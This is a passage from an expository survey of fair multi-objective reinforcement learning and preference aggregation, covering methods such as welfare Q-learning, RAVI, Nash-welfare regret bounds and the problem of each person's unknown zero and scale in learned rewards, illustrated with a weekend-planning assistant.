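These programmes require the designer to know how one state leads to the next. Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a way to learn a maxmin policy by trial and error instead. They used the linear programme's *dual*, a second problem with the same optimal value. The dual of maxmin is to find the weights that minimise the highest achievable weighted sum.

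For the original three plans, let Ana's weight be w and Ben's 1 − w. The weighted sum is then 10w for plan A, 4(1 − w) for B, and 3 + 3w for C. The highest of these sums is smallest at w = 1/7, where B and C both give 3.43, the maxmin value. This makes the maxmin value easier to find, because an ordinary learning algorithm can maximise a weighted sum. Park and colleagues prove that the highest weighted sum is a convex function of the weights, so an algorithm can find the weights that minimise it by adjusting them gradually.

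But finding the right weights isn't enough to find the right policy. At w = 1/7, plans B and C tie, and so do all their mixtures. An ordinary algorithm settles on one action in each state, so it might choose B every weekend and leave Ana with nothing. Park and colleagues give a similar example with three actions, worth (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) to two people. The right weights are equal, and an ordinary algorithm then always takes the first action or always takes the second. Either way one person gets nothing, although an even mixture of the two actions would give each person 1.5.

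Their solution is to add a small bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how random the policy is. In a problem with one state, the probability of each action is then proportional to

exp(weighted reward / α)

where α sets the size of the bonus. With α = 0.1, Ana's weight rises slightly, from 0.143 to 0.147, and the assistant plans C 57% of the time and B 43%, as it should. Park and colleagues built a learning algorithm on this idea, and it achieved higher minimum returns than earlier methods on the tasks they tried. The policy it learns is random, however, so it is fair only on average.

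### Averages and what people actually get

Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, distinguish three points at which a designer can apply a welfare function:

- To expected returns. The designer averages each person's return over all the ways a run could go, and then calculates welfare. Researchers call this *scalarised expected returns*.
- To actual returns. The designer calculates welfare for each completed run, and then averages over the runs. This is *expected scalarised returns*.
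- To the rewards at each step, adding up the results.

All three give the same answer for the utilitarian sum, but not for a product. The table compares four policies over a year of weekends and shows returns as averages per weekend.

| Policy | Product of expected returns | Expected product of actual returns | Average product on a single weekend |
|---|---|---|---|
| C every weekend | 18 | 18 | 18 |
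| A and B in turn | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| A coin toss between A and B every weekend | 10 | 9.8 | 0 |
| One coin toss, then the same plan all year | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Taking turns scores 10 over the year but zero on any one weekend, because either Ana or Ben gets nothing that weekend. An assistant that scored each weekend separately would therefore rate taking turns the same as always planning A. If it scored expected returns, it would rate taking turns the same as a single toss that leaves one of them with nothing all year. Only the score for actual returns distinguishes taking turns from both alternatives.

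The gap between expected and actual returns shrinks over longer runs if luck evens out. Over a month of four weekends, a coin toss every weekend scores only 7.5, because in one month out of eight the same person wins all four tosses. Over a year it scores 9.8.

Mertens and colleagues recommend expected returns for cases like a company that processes many videos every day, and actual returns for cases like a patient who will go through a treatment only once. For a shared assistant, the choice depends on whether the same people face enough similar decisions for their luck to even out. Expected returns are good enough for a team whose assistant books a meeting every week. But if an assistant plans a couple's only holiday of the year, or divides up the care of a sick parent, the designer should use actual returns.

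The same is true of a product that thousands of households use. If it always favoured one partner in half the households and the other partner in the rest, the averages across households could look fair even though one partner in every household always lost. Scoring each step separately makes sense for harms that nobody can make up for later, such as serving a meal that one household member is allergic to.

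Some problems involve several of these timescales at once. Mertens and colleagues simulated a company that assigns three workers to three tasks involving toxic substances over a 30-day month. Less skilled workers receive a higher dose from the same task. A policy trained on actual monthly doses rotated the workers and kept all three near the monthly limit, though they sometimes exceeded the daily one. A policy trained on expected doses protected the two most experienced workers and tended to leave the worst task to the third. Training on daily, monthly and long-term effects together sacrificed the third worker even more often.

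Mertens and colleagues conclude that this company needs more workers or better protection, and that the field lacks good methods for combining timescales. Their experiment was a small illustration with three training runs per method. The result also depends on their adding up the three workers' safety scores. Once the policy couldn't keep everyone safe, sacrificing one worker's safety could raise the total. Multiplying the scores or maximizing the lowest one would have made this much less attractive.

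The choice between the product and the geometric mean also matters when a designer scores actual returns. Suppose one policy gives two people (9, 9) in good years and (1, 1) in equally common bad years, while another always gives them (5, 5). The average product is 41 for the risky policy and 25 for the steady one, so the product favours the risky policy. The average geometric mean is 5 for both, and the average logarithm of the product favours the steady policy. A designer who wants fairness between people without favouring risk should therefore avoid the plain product here.

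### Why the assistant has to remember

When actual returns count, the best plan for this weekend depends on what people have already received. Suppose two weekends of a three-weekend run have passed. The table shows the product of Ana's and Ben's totals after each possible choice for the third.

| Plans so far | Totals so far | If A is next | If B is next | If C is next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | (20, 0) | 0 | **80** | 78 |
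| B, B | (0, 8) | **80** | 0 | 66 |
| C, C | (12, 6) | 132 | 120 | **162** |

The options are the same in every row, but the best choice differs. A *stationary* policy, which looks only at the current state, can't choose differently from row to row unless the state includes the totals. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to an AI assistant that buys groceries for a household whose members like different desserts. What it should buy this week depends on who got their favourite in previous weeks.

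They also give an example of how much worse an assistant can do without memory. Chance gives one of n people a reward of 1, then the assistant chooses one person to leave out and everybody else gets 1. If it remembers who was lucky, it can leave that person out, so everyone ends with 1 and the geometric mean is 1. A stationary policy doesn't use that history, so it leaves out the right person with probability 1/n. Otherwise somebody ends with nothing and the geometric mean is 0, so the expected score is 0.5 for two people and 0.2 for five. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that policies that use history can also beat every stationary one under the generalised Gini objective.

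The usual remedy is to make each person's total so far part of the state. *AETDICE* (2026), a method for learning from recorded data, combines this with a new reward, the increase in welfare at each step. If the assistant plans A and then B, the product of the totals stays at 0 after the first step and rises to 40 after the second, so the rewards are 0 and 40. The rewards always add up to the final welfare, so an algorithm designed for a single reward can maximise it. However, including the totals makes the number of states much larger.

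### Welfare Q-learning

Assuming the standard conjecture that P ≠ NP, Fan and colleagues prove that no efficient method can reliably get close to the highest expected Nash welfare of actual returns, even if nothing in the environment is random. Their proof starts from the problem of dividing things that can't be split, such as furniture. Suppose the assistant sees one item at a time and decides who gets it. The policy with the highest Nash welfare then gives the best division of the furniture, and earlier work had shown that finding a division within a certain constant factor of the best is NP-hard.

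Using expected returns avoids this obstacle. If a policy gives Ana a table with 50% probability, her expected return is the same as if she got half a table, so the goods can be treated as divisible, and the concave programme can solve that problem.

Fan and colleagues therefore designed an algorithm that aims for good policies without guaranteeing the best one. Ordinary *Q-learning* keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each state and action, which estimates the future return from taking that action. Their version, *Welfare Q-learning*, keeps a separate estimate for each person, along with each person's total so far. At each step it does the following:

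1. For every available action, add the estimated future returns to the totals so far and calculate the welfare of the result. Take the action with the highest welfare, or occasionally a random one in order to explore.
2. Observe everyone's reward r and the next state s′.
3. Find the action a* in s′ whose estimated future returns have the highest welfare by themselves.
4. Move the old estimate a little towards the new evidence: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a*) − Q(s, a)]. Here α is the learning rate and γ reduces the value of later rewards.
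5. Add the rewards, discounted in the same way, to the totals.

The totals affect step 1 but not step 3, so the table predicts what would happen if everyone started from zero. If Ana has already had two trips, the algorithm can favour Ben now, but its estimates don't reflect that it will keep favouring him later.

Fan and colleagues also present a proof that the estimates always converge, but it relies on the false claim that a small change in the table causes only a small change in the estimates that step 3 selects. If two actions have estimates of (4, 1) and (1, 4), a tiny change can switch the selection from one to the other, which changes each person's estimate by 3. The algorithm may still converge in practice, but the proof doesn't show that it always will.

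They tested it in two simulated grid worlds and averaged the results over 50 runs. In the first, a taxi serves several routes and can carry one passenger at a time. Each route counts as a person and gets a reward of 30 for every delivery. In the second, an agent collects gold, gems and swords that appear and disappear at random, and each type of resource counts as a person.

Fan and colleagues compared Welfare Q-learning with three alternatives. The first used a sum with fixed weights, chosen to give the highest Nash welfare. The second used the table from Welfare Q-learning but ignored the totals so far. The third switched at regular intervals between policies that were each best for one person. Fan and colleagues searched for the best interval, which was 227 steps for the taxi.

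Welfare Q-learning had the highest Nash welfare in both environments. In the taxi world, the fixed weights produced the highest total reward but the lowest Nash welfare, because the taxi concentrated on the easiest routes. The same table without the totals did worse than the full algorithm on both measures, so remembering the past helped. Switching between policies worked almost as well as Welfare Q-learning for the taxi, where taking turns is sensible. It did worse at gathering resources, because the agent walked past useful items of the wrong type.

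The resource world also showed the effect of changing one person's scale. The agent with fixed weights tended to neglect swords when every item was worth 10, but pursued them and ignored gems when swords were worth 50. Welfare Q-learning collected roughly the same mix in both cases. Its main practical weakness was slower learning as the number of routes grew.

### Planning ahead with the totals

Three of the same researchers later found a way to plan ahead properly. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, show that the best policy needs to know only the current state, everyone's totals so far and the number of steps left. If V is the highest expected welfare from some point onwards, R is the list of totals and t is the number of steps left, then without discounting

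V(s, R, t) = the largest value, over actions a, of the average of V(s′, R + r(s, a), t − 1)

At the end, V is the welfare of the totals. The three-weekend table above shows the last step of this calculation. Their algorithm, *Reward-Aware Value Iteration* (RAVI), works backwards from the end, rounding the totals to limit the number of cases. It gets as close to the best policy as the designer likes if the rounding is fine enough and the welfare function doesn't jump or become infinitely steep.

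Peng and colleagues also explain why fixed weights fail in a different way when actual returns matter. Suppose a taxi has time for three rides in neighbourhood A, two in neighbourhood B, or one in each. The results are (3, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). Only the last serves both neighbourhoods, but no set of weights selects it, because it lies below the line between the other two. A designer who cared about expected returns could toss a coin between (3, 0) and (0, 2) each day, for an average of (1.5, 1), but the toss would leave one neighbourhood without a taxi every day.

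The next table gives the Nash welfare of four methods in a larger taxi world. "Switching" means alternating between the best policies for each route, which were computed with full knowledge of the map.

| Routes | RAVI | Welfare Q-learning | Switching | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.56 | 5.34 | 6.41 | 0 |
| 3 | 5.00 | 2.80 | 3.46 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.19 | 1.60 | 1.12 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.31 | 1.18 | 0 | 0 |

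RAVI generally did best, but part of its advantage over Welfare Q-learning came from being given the map in advance. It scored lower than switching (3.0 against 4.1) when the objective was maxmin and there were two routes. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the tests used coarser rounding than the guarantee requires.

RAVI's main limitation is that the computation grows quickly with the number of people. With 100 steps and totals rounded to whole units, there are about 10,000 possible combinations of totals for two people, 10 billion for five, and a trillion for six, the most that can share Google's CC. Peng and colleagues made the calculation about 560 times faster by running it on a graphics processor, but adding one person can cancel much of that gain. The method is practical for a couple with a simple planning problem. Peng and colleagues leave larger groups as an open problem.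 For environments with many more states, they suggest giving the totals to a neural network as an extra input.

*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) points out a further drawback of any method that uses totals. An ordinary policy doesn't need rewards after training, but a policy that depends on totals needs them to keep the totals up to date. A weekend planner would have to keep asking Ana and Ben how their weekends went, or use a learned model to predict it. Small errors in such a model can add up. If it overestimated Ben's enjoyment by half a unit every weekend, the assistant's total for him would be 26 units too high after a year, and it would favour Ana to compensate. Occasionally asking both of them directly would be a sensible check.

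### How much experience fair learning takes

Mandal and Gan studied how quickly an assistant can learn a fair policy when it doesn't know how its actions affect the state. They first asked which objective it should learn, and proposed four axioms for ranking policies by people's expected returns:

- If a policy is better for someone and worse for nobody, it ranks higher.
- People's names don't matter.
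- If one policy ranks between two others, some combination of those two ranks equal to it.
- The ranking of two policies depends only on the ratio between each person's returns under them.

They prove that only Nash social welfare satisfies all four axioms, provided that every state has at least four actions. The result adapts Kaneko and Nakamura's theorem to series of decisions. Maxmin violates the first axiom because it ignores gains to people who aren't the worst off, and both maxmin and generalised Gini violate the axiom about ratios. The result depends mainly on the axiom about ratios, which rules out comparing the size of Ben's gains with Ana's. The theorem is therefore a good reason to choose Nash social welfare if the designer can't make such comparisons, but it doesn't show that a designer who can make them should ignore them.

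Their learning algorithm works in *episodes*, each with the same number of steps. Before each episode, it considers every way the environment might work that fits its observations so far. It picks the combination of environment and policy with the highest welfare, follows that policy during the episode and then updates its observations. This optimism makes it explore, because a part of the environment it has observed little might be very good.

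*Regret* is the total welfare lost over all episodes compared with following the best policy from the start. The table shows Mandal and Gan's bounds for n people, S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1. It leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Objective | Regret is at most | In the worst case, regret is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | H²S√(AT) | √(HSAT) |
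| Generalised Gini | H²S√(AT) | √(HSAT) |
| Nash (product) | nHⁿ⁺¹S√(AT) | n(H/2)ⁿ√(SAT) |

All of these bounds grow with the square root of T, so the average loss per episode shrinks as the assistant learns. But the bounds for Nash welfare also grow exponentially with the number of people, which seems a serious objection to using it.

Most of this growth comes from the units. Mandal and Gan define Nash welfare as the product of people's returns. With 10 steps and five people, each return can be as high as 10 and the product as high as 100,000, while the minimum can't exceed 10. If we divide each upper bound by the highest possible score, the Nash bound becomes nHS√(AT) and the maxmin bound becomes HS√(AT), so they differ only by a factor of n. The geometric mean never exceeds H, and it would select the same policy as the product because the objective here uses expected returns.

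A different problem with the geometric mean is that it is very steep near zero. Suppose four people have a utility of 1 and a fifth has 0.01. If a mistake reduces the fifth person's utility to zero, the product falls by only 0.01, but the geometric mean falls from 0.40 to zero. To achieve a high geometric mean, an assistant therefore has to learn very accurately what people with almost nothing would get from each option.

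Researchers have measured this effect in *multi-armed bandits*, learning problems with a single state in which the learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. In 2021, Safwan Hossain, Evi Micha and Nisarg Shah introduced a version where each option gives each person a different payoff and the learner aims for the highest Nash product. Regret in their version grows with √T. *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization* (2024) uses the geometric mean instead, and the regret of its algorithm grows with T^((N−1)/N) for N people. By this bound, halving the average loss per round takes 4 times as many rounds with two people and 32 times as many with five. The bound no longer depends on the number of people if the learner can see what every option would have given everyone, not just the option it chose. More people therefore make Nash welfare harder to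 learn, but not for the reason Mandal and Gan's table suggests.

Maxmin is easier to learn, especially if the same people take part in every episode and care about their totals. For this case Mandal and Gan set up a game between two algorithms. One learns a policy that maximises a weighted sum of rewards, and the other keeps moving weight towards whoever is behind. This improves their regret bound by a factor of H. For Ana and Ben, the weights would move back and forth around the point where plans B and C tie. The assistant would switch to C whenever Ana fell behind and to B whenever Ben did. Changing the weights over time produces the fair mixture, which no fixed weights can single out.

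Later work on bandits sets different fairness requirements for the learner. *Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits with Minimum Reward Guarantee Fairness* (2025) maximises total welfare while guaranteeing each person a minimum, much like a welfare floor. It measures lost welfare and broken guarantees separately, because a learner can achieve more total welfare than the best fair policy by giving some people less than their guaranteed minimum. In *Fair Algorithms with Probing for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025), the learner can check the current value of some options before assigning them, for example when matching drivers with passengers. Siddharth Barman and colleagues consider a different person arriving in each round and take the geometric mean over rounds, so the learner can't experiment on early users just to benefit later ones.

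Two papers use more realistic kinds of reward. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) describes each option by several qualities that people weigh differently and measures regret with the Nash product. *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (2026) aims to maximize Nash social welfare when the learner sees only which of two options a user prefers, not a numerical reward.

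## Can each person's utility be learned from feedback?

The learning methods above require a measure of how much each plan is worth to each person. An assistant built on a language model usually has to estimate this from people's choices between pairs of responses, and standard training pools everyone's choices.

### What pooling does

In the earlier example from Zhong and colleagues, half the people value options A, B and C at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half value them at 0, ½ and 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone in the first half chooses A over B 62% of the time, and someone in the second half does so 38% of the time. When the comparisons from both halves are pooled, each option beats each of the others exactly half the time, so a reward model fitted to the pool gives all three the same score. With a limited number of comparisons, chance will put one option slightly ahead, and if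 that is A or C, half the people get an option they value at 0. If the developers fit a separate reward model to each half's comparisons, they can see that B is a compromise worth ½ to everyone.

Pooling doesn't always end in a tie. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that with enough data and a flexible enough model, a pooled reward ranks responses by their *Borda count*, a score from an 18th-century voting rule. Here, a response's Borda count is the chance that a random person prefers it to another randomly drawn response.

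Suppose Ana and Ben answer by the Bradley–Terry formula, with their utilities as scores. Plan C then beats a randomly drawn alternative 56% of the time, plan A 51% and plan B 43%, so the pooled reward model ranks C first although A has the highest total utility. Ana prefers A to B by 10 points and Ben prefers B to A by only 4, but both nearly always choose their favourite of the two, so their answers almost cancel out. Ben prefers B to C by only 1 point, so he chooses C over B 27% of the time, which puts C ahead.

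That is a good result for Ben, but it depends on which plans the developers compare. If the comparisons included eight slightly different versions of plan A, C would face A more often and B less often, and A would rank first. This could easily happen, because language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many near-copies, though someone still has to decide how similar two responses must be to count as copies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that pooling does not recover a neutral "human preference".

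### A reward for each party

Zhong and colleagues keep people's comparisons apart. A *party* in their method is a person or a group with lasting preferences, and the data record which party each comparison came from. The latest version of the method has four steps:

1. Describe each response by a list of d features, and assume that each party's reward is a weighted sum of them, plus a constant that is the same for everyone. The Bradley–Terry model links these rewards to the party's choices.
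2. Assume that people's tastes differ in only a few ways. For weekends, hundreds of features might reduce to cost, effort and company. These r shared directions are the same for everybody, but each party gives them its own weights. Estimate the directions and all the weights together from everyone's comparisons.
3. Put a *confidence set* around each party's estimate, containing every reward function that remains plausible given the data.
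4. For each policy, find the lowest Nash social welfare that these sets allow. Choose the policy for which this worst case is best.

The last step keeps the assistant from choosing plans that look good only because it knows little about them. Suppose plan C is worth between 5.8 and 6.2 to Ana and between 2.8 and 3.2 to Ben. A new plan E seems better, at 7 for Ana and 3 for Ben, but Ben has compared few plans like it, so its value to him could be anywhere from 1 to 5. Even if Ana's 7 is certain, E's product could be as low as 7, while C's is at least 5.8 × 2.8 = 16.2. The assistant therefore keeps to C until it learns more about Ben's preferences.

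Zhong and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the welfare lost compared with the best policy is at most a constant times

C* × √[(r² + dr² log d / M + log(M/δ)) / n]

where M is the number of parties and n is the number of comparisons from each. C* measures how well the comparisons cover the kinds of responses that the best policy would choose, and is larger when they cover them poorly. The proof also requires the parties' tastes to vary in all r directions.

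For a given accuracy, the number of comparisons each party must supply is proportional to the expression in round brackets. The table shows the value of this expression for 1,000 features, three shared directions and δ = 0.05. An earlier bound for learning each party's reward separately has roughly d (here 1,000) in place of this expression.

| Parties | Value with shared directions |
|---|---|
| 10 | 6,231 |
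| 100 | 638 |
| 1,000 | 81 |
| 10,000 | 27 |

With 1,000 parties, each needs to supply about a twelfth as many comparisons as it would alone, but with 10, the guarantee is worse than for separate learning. A couple like Ana and Ben would therefore benefit only if the provider learned the shared directions from many other households. The theorem also applies only if each party supplies many more comparisons than there are features, so it doesn't guarantee that a few dozen answers from Ben would be enough.

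Zhong and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with 24 parties in three groups with different tastes. Half the parties supplied twice as many comparisons as the others. The method lost less Nash welfare than separate learning or pooling at every sample size, from 150 to 3,000 comparisons per party. Separate learning improved with more data, but pooling's loss stayed large even when every party had equal weight in the pool. The simulation had only nine possible actions and no language model, so it confirms the theory but doesn't show that the method works at scale.

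The method also covers cyclic preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no reward function can represent. For these, it averages the parties' preferences for each pair of options and looks for a *von Neumann winner*, a random mixture of options that people prefer to any other mixture at least half the time.

### One answer from each person is too few

Many datasets don't record who gave which answer, so developers can only guess at the groups, for instance by clustering. If each person answers only one question, even perfect statistics can't support an egalitarian objective. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both have the same total utility, but Nash social welfare favours the first. However, a 50–50 split in people's choices could come from everyone being indifferent or from two halves with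 strong opposite preferences.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences, if the developers can choose the questions freely and ask enough people. The second comparison helps distinguish a split group from an indifferent one. In a split group, each person keeps choosing the same side on similar questions, whereas if everyone is indifferent, one answer doesn't help predict the next. One comparison per person is enough if people also say whether their preference is strong.

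This improvement is easy to make, but Ge and colleagues assume that everyone's preferences have the same overall strength, and they note that Nash welfare makes sense only if all utilities are positive. Comparisons can't confirm that either condition holds.

### The missing zero

Comparisons reveal only differences between scores, so they leave each person's zero unknown, and the Nash choice depends on it. If we add 100 to every utility in the weekend example, the products become

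- plan A: 110 × 100 = 11,000
- plan C: 106 × 103 = 10,918
- plan B: 100 × 104 = 10,400

and Nash social welfare now agrees with the sum that A is best. To see why, add a constant c to both utilities and multiply out:

(u₁ + c)(u₂ + c) = c² + c(u₁ + u₂) + u₁u₂

The first term is the same for every plan. The second is the ordinary sum multiplied by c, so it outweighs the original product once c is large enough. The second term is 10c for A and 9c for C, while the original product is 0 for A and 18 for C, so A scores higher when c is more than 18. If the assistant can mix plans, it starts to include A when c passes 6 and chooses only A once c reaches 30.

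The same thing happens in larger groups. For n people, the logarithm of the product is

Σ log(uᵢ + c) ≈ n log c + (Σuᵢ)/c − (Σuᵢ²)/(2c²)

When c is large, the sum of utilities determines the ranking, and the last term, which favours equal utilities, matters only when two sums are almost the same. In Zhong and colleagues' example with options A, B and C, all the sums are equal, so the compromise ranks first whatever the value of c. The example therefore shows why it is useful to keep each person's feedback separate, but it doesn't show the problem with the zero point.

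Their method requires such a constant because every utility must be positive. They require the constant to be larger than the magnitude of any reward the model allows, and they acknowledge that different constants can lead to different policies. If a designer sets the reward limit at 100 to be safe, but real rewards stay below 10, the assistant will behave almost like a utilitarian one even though it is called Nash.

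The sum has no such problem. Maxmin has it only if people's constants differ, which comparisons can't rule out.

### The uncertain scale

The size of a learned reward also depends on how consistently a person answers. With a consistency parameter η, the formula becomes

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−η(u₁ − u₂)))

From the data, we can estimate only η multiplied by the difference in utility, so someone who cares a lot but answers carelessly looks the same as someone who cares little but answers carefully. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that doubling the noise in a person's answers has the same effect as halving every difference in utility. Either change would make a person who chose the better option 90% of the time choose it 75% of the time.

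Suppose one person is half as consistent as the other, so their learned utilities are half as large as they should be. If the zeros are correct, the table shows what Ana and Ben actually get under each rule.

| Rule | Equally consistent | Ana half as consistent | Ben half as consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | (10, 0) | (6, 3) | (10, 0) |
| Nash social welfare | (6, 3) | (6, 3) | (6, 3) |
| Maxmin | (3.43, 3.43) | (6, 3) | (1.85, 3.69) |

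If Ana answers while watching television, she loses 4 under the sum and gains more than 2.5 under maxmin, although her tastes haven't changed. The choice under Nash social welfare stays the same, because it doesn't depend on the scale of each person's utility.

Very consistent answers cause a different problem. Under the original formula, Ana would choose C over A about once in 56 comparisons, and B over A only once in 22,000. If she never chooses B over A in the data, the best-fitting score gap between them is infinite, and training stops at whatever limit the developers set on the size of scores. The learned gaps then partly reflect that limit, which can distort the Nash choice too, because that choice depends on where C's score falls between those of Ana's best and worst plans.

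People may also care about things that no single comparison can express. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) point out that some wishes concern a decision rule as a whole. For example, Ben might want neither of them to get their way every time, so his choice between A and C for this weekend depends on what happens on other weekends. Flanigan and Si prove that some such wishes cannot be detected from comparisons. They also consider people whose own priorities conflict, and find in simulations that letting them answer "undecided" can greatly reduce the number of questions needed.

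### Measuring gains from a baseline

Comparisons don't reveal the zero or the scale of each person's utility, but the Nash bargaining solution depends on neither. Measuring gains from the reference policy cancels the zero, and rescaling a person's utility doesn't change which policy maximizes the product of gains. However, the result then depends on how the reference language model tends to respond.

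A designer can keep the advantage without relying on the model's usual behavior by including a real alternative in the comparisons. If Ben sometimes chooses between a plan and an unplanned weekend, the assistant can estimate how much better each plan is for him than no plan. This seems the best remedy for a designer who wants to use Nash's rule, if the alternative is a fair disagreement point. It doesn't help with the sum or maxmin, because the relative size of Ana's and Ben's units is still unknown.

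Questions about gambles, like those used to get the numbers in the weekend example, would make the estimates more reliable. Careless mistakes make it harder to tell exactly when Ana switches from plan C to a gamble, but they don't necessarily shift that point in either direction.

### Rescaling to each person's range

Another remedy, which Peitler also favours, is to set each person's worst outcome to 0 and their best to 1. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) compares this to "one person, one vote". When combining rewards learned from several experts, *MORAL* (2022) similarly divides each reward by the return that the expert's own policy achieves. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) measures returns relative to a random policy's and scales them by the best possible return, though to compare tasks, not people.

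After rescaling, plan C is worth 0.6 to Ana and 0.75 to Ben, so maximizing the sum selects it. Maximizing the minimum utility (maxmin) leads to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The choice between rules therefore matters less than it did before rescaling.

However, the result depends on which plans are on the list. Suppose the list also includes a plan F that is worth nothing to Ana and −12 to Ben. Nobody would choose it, but Ben's range now runs from −12 to 4, so plan A is worth 0.75 to him and C 0.94. The totals are 1.75 for A and 1.54 for C, so A is chosen again and Ben gets nothing he wants. A language model can produce countless terrible responses, so its designer would have to decide which ones to include when setting each person's range.

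Rescaling also treats mild preferences as if they were strong. Cy, who joined Ana and Ben in an earlier example, valued B at 0.5, C at 0.4 and A at 0.3. Rescaled, these become 1, 0.5 and 0. The total for the three people is then 2 for B and 1.85 for C, so the assistant plans B every weekend and Ana gets nothing. This happens because a difference of 0.2 for Cy now counts as much as a difference of 10 for Ana. Rescaling is defensible if nobody can say whose feelings are stronger, but it ignores any good evidence that Cy hardly minds.

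### Asking for ratings

People could also rate each response on a fixed scale, which seems to supply both a zero and a unit, but they use such scales very differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators rated images from 1 to 5, and their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One annotator gave a 1 or a 5 in 10% of cases and another in 81%. The annotators agreed more closely when they compared images in pairs. If Ana and Ben differed this much, an assistant using maxmin would favour whoever gave lower marks.

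Ratings are still useful alongside comparisons. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) notes that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down can be quicker to give than a comparison but is poor at separating options of similar quality. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, fit one model to both kinds of answer and find that together they can recover scores more accurately than either alone. But greater accuracy doesn't make one person's 4 out of 5 equal to another's. The same doubt applies to asking people whether a preference is "strong" and to inferring how much they care from how long they take to answer.

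*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) proposes a method in which people report probabilities over the options, so their rewards don't have to be combined. Everyone has the same total probability to distribute, so this method, like rescaling, treats people as equally concerned about the choice.

### Bargaining without utilities

*Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (Gupta, Karabag and colleagues, 2025) goes further, with a method that uses no utility numbers. The method suits decisions with continuous settings, such as a temperature or a budget. It requires only each person's favourite setting and the direction in which that person would most like to move from any given setting.

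They first prove that no method that knows only these directions can always find the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Their example has one setting between 0 and 1, which we can think of as a thermostat with Ana's favourite temperature at 0 and Ben's at 1. If Ana's discomfort is x², Ben's is (1 − x)², and each has a discomfort of 1 if they don't agree, both solutions are at ½. If Ana's discomfort is x⁴ instead, the Nash solution moves to about 0.6. But in both cases Ana always wants to go down and Ben always wants to go up, so a method that sees only the directions can't tell the two cases apart.

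Simply adding up the directions doesn't work either. Ana's and Ben's cancel at every point, so the thermostat would stay wherever it started. Gupta and colleagues therefore weight each person's direction by the distance to their favourite:

new setting = old setting + step size × Σ (distance to person i's favourite × direction person i prefers)

The thermostat now settles at ½ from any starting point. The method treats people symmetrically, and transforming someone's utility function doesn't change the result as long as the function still ranks the settings in the same order. In a simulation with ten agents arranging themselves on a plane, Gupta and colleagues squared the costs of half the agents. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions shifted in favour of those agents, while the solution from Gupta and colleagues' method stayed the same.

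The method gets this protection by replacing differences in utility with distances between settings, but these need units too. If a decision involves both a temperature and a budget, measuring the budget in pence instead of pounds changes how far people are from their favourites and can change the outcome. When there is only one setting, the method always ends at the average of people's favourites, so Ben could raise the temperature by naming a favourite higher than his real one. The method also ignores how much people care. If Ben has a medical condition that makes cold rooms dangerous, his distance from his favourite counts no more than Ana's.

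The proof that the method always converges assumes that utilities are smooth and strongly curved, and that the best compromises lie away from the edges of the feasible set. The weekend example doesn't fit these assumptions, because Ana's and Ben's favourites are corners of that set. Gupta and colleagues also show how to estimate directions from yes-or-no comparisons. They tested this with ten simulated investors sharing a portfolio, allowing up to 10,000 comparisons per investor at every step. Accuracy improved with more comparisons, and portfolios with more stocks required more comparisons. Real people would not answer that many questions, so for now the method suits software agents better than households.

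### Whose feedback to collect

Developers also have to decide whom to ask. They increasingly use language models to predict people's preferences and collect real answers for only some comparisons. The models predict some people's preferences less accurately than others', so the training data can represent those people poorly.

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, treat this as a welfare problem. They score each person by the accuracy of the labels that represent them, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and combine the scores with a power function like those behind the power means. Unlike utility, accuracy has a natural scale that is the same for everybody, so the missing zero and unit cause no trouble here. The value of asking someone one more question is roughly

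expected error removed × the person's weight × (current accuracy + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

Developers can use the weight to prioritise a chosen group, and a lower ρ gives more priority to people whose labels are still inaccurate. Other language models estimate the likely errors. The algorithm repeatedly picks the question with the highest value, and Ding and colleagues prove that this maximises the estimated welfare for a given number of questions.

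They tested it on simulated people from several regions, with real labels for 20% of comparisons. The table shows accuracy out of 100 for the African dataset. The target group is a random tenth of the people.

| Method | Average | Worst-represented tenth | Target group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real labels | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| Random questions | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| Maximise average accuracy | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
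| Double weight for target group, ρ = −5 | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

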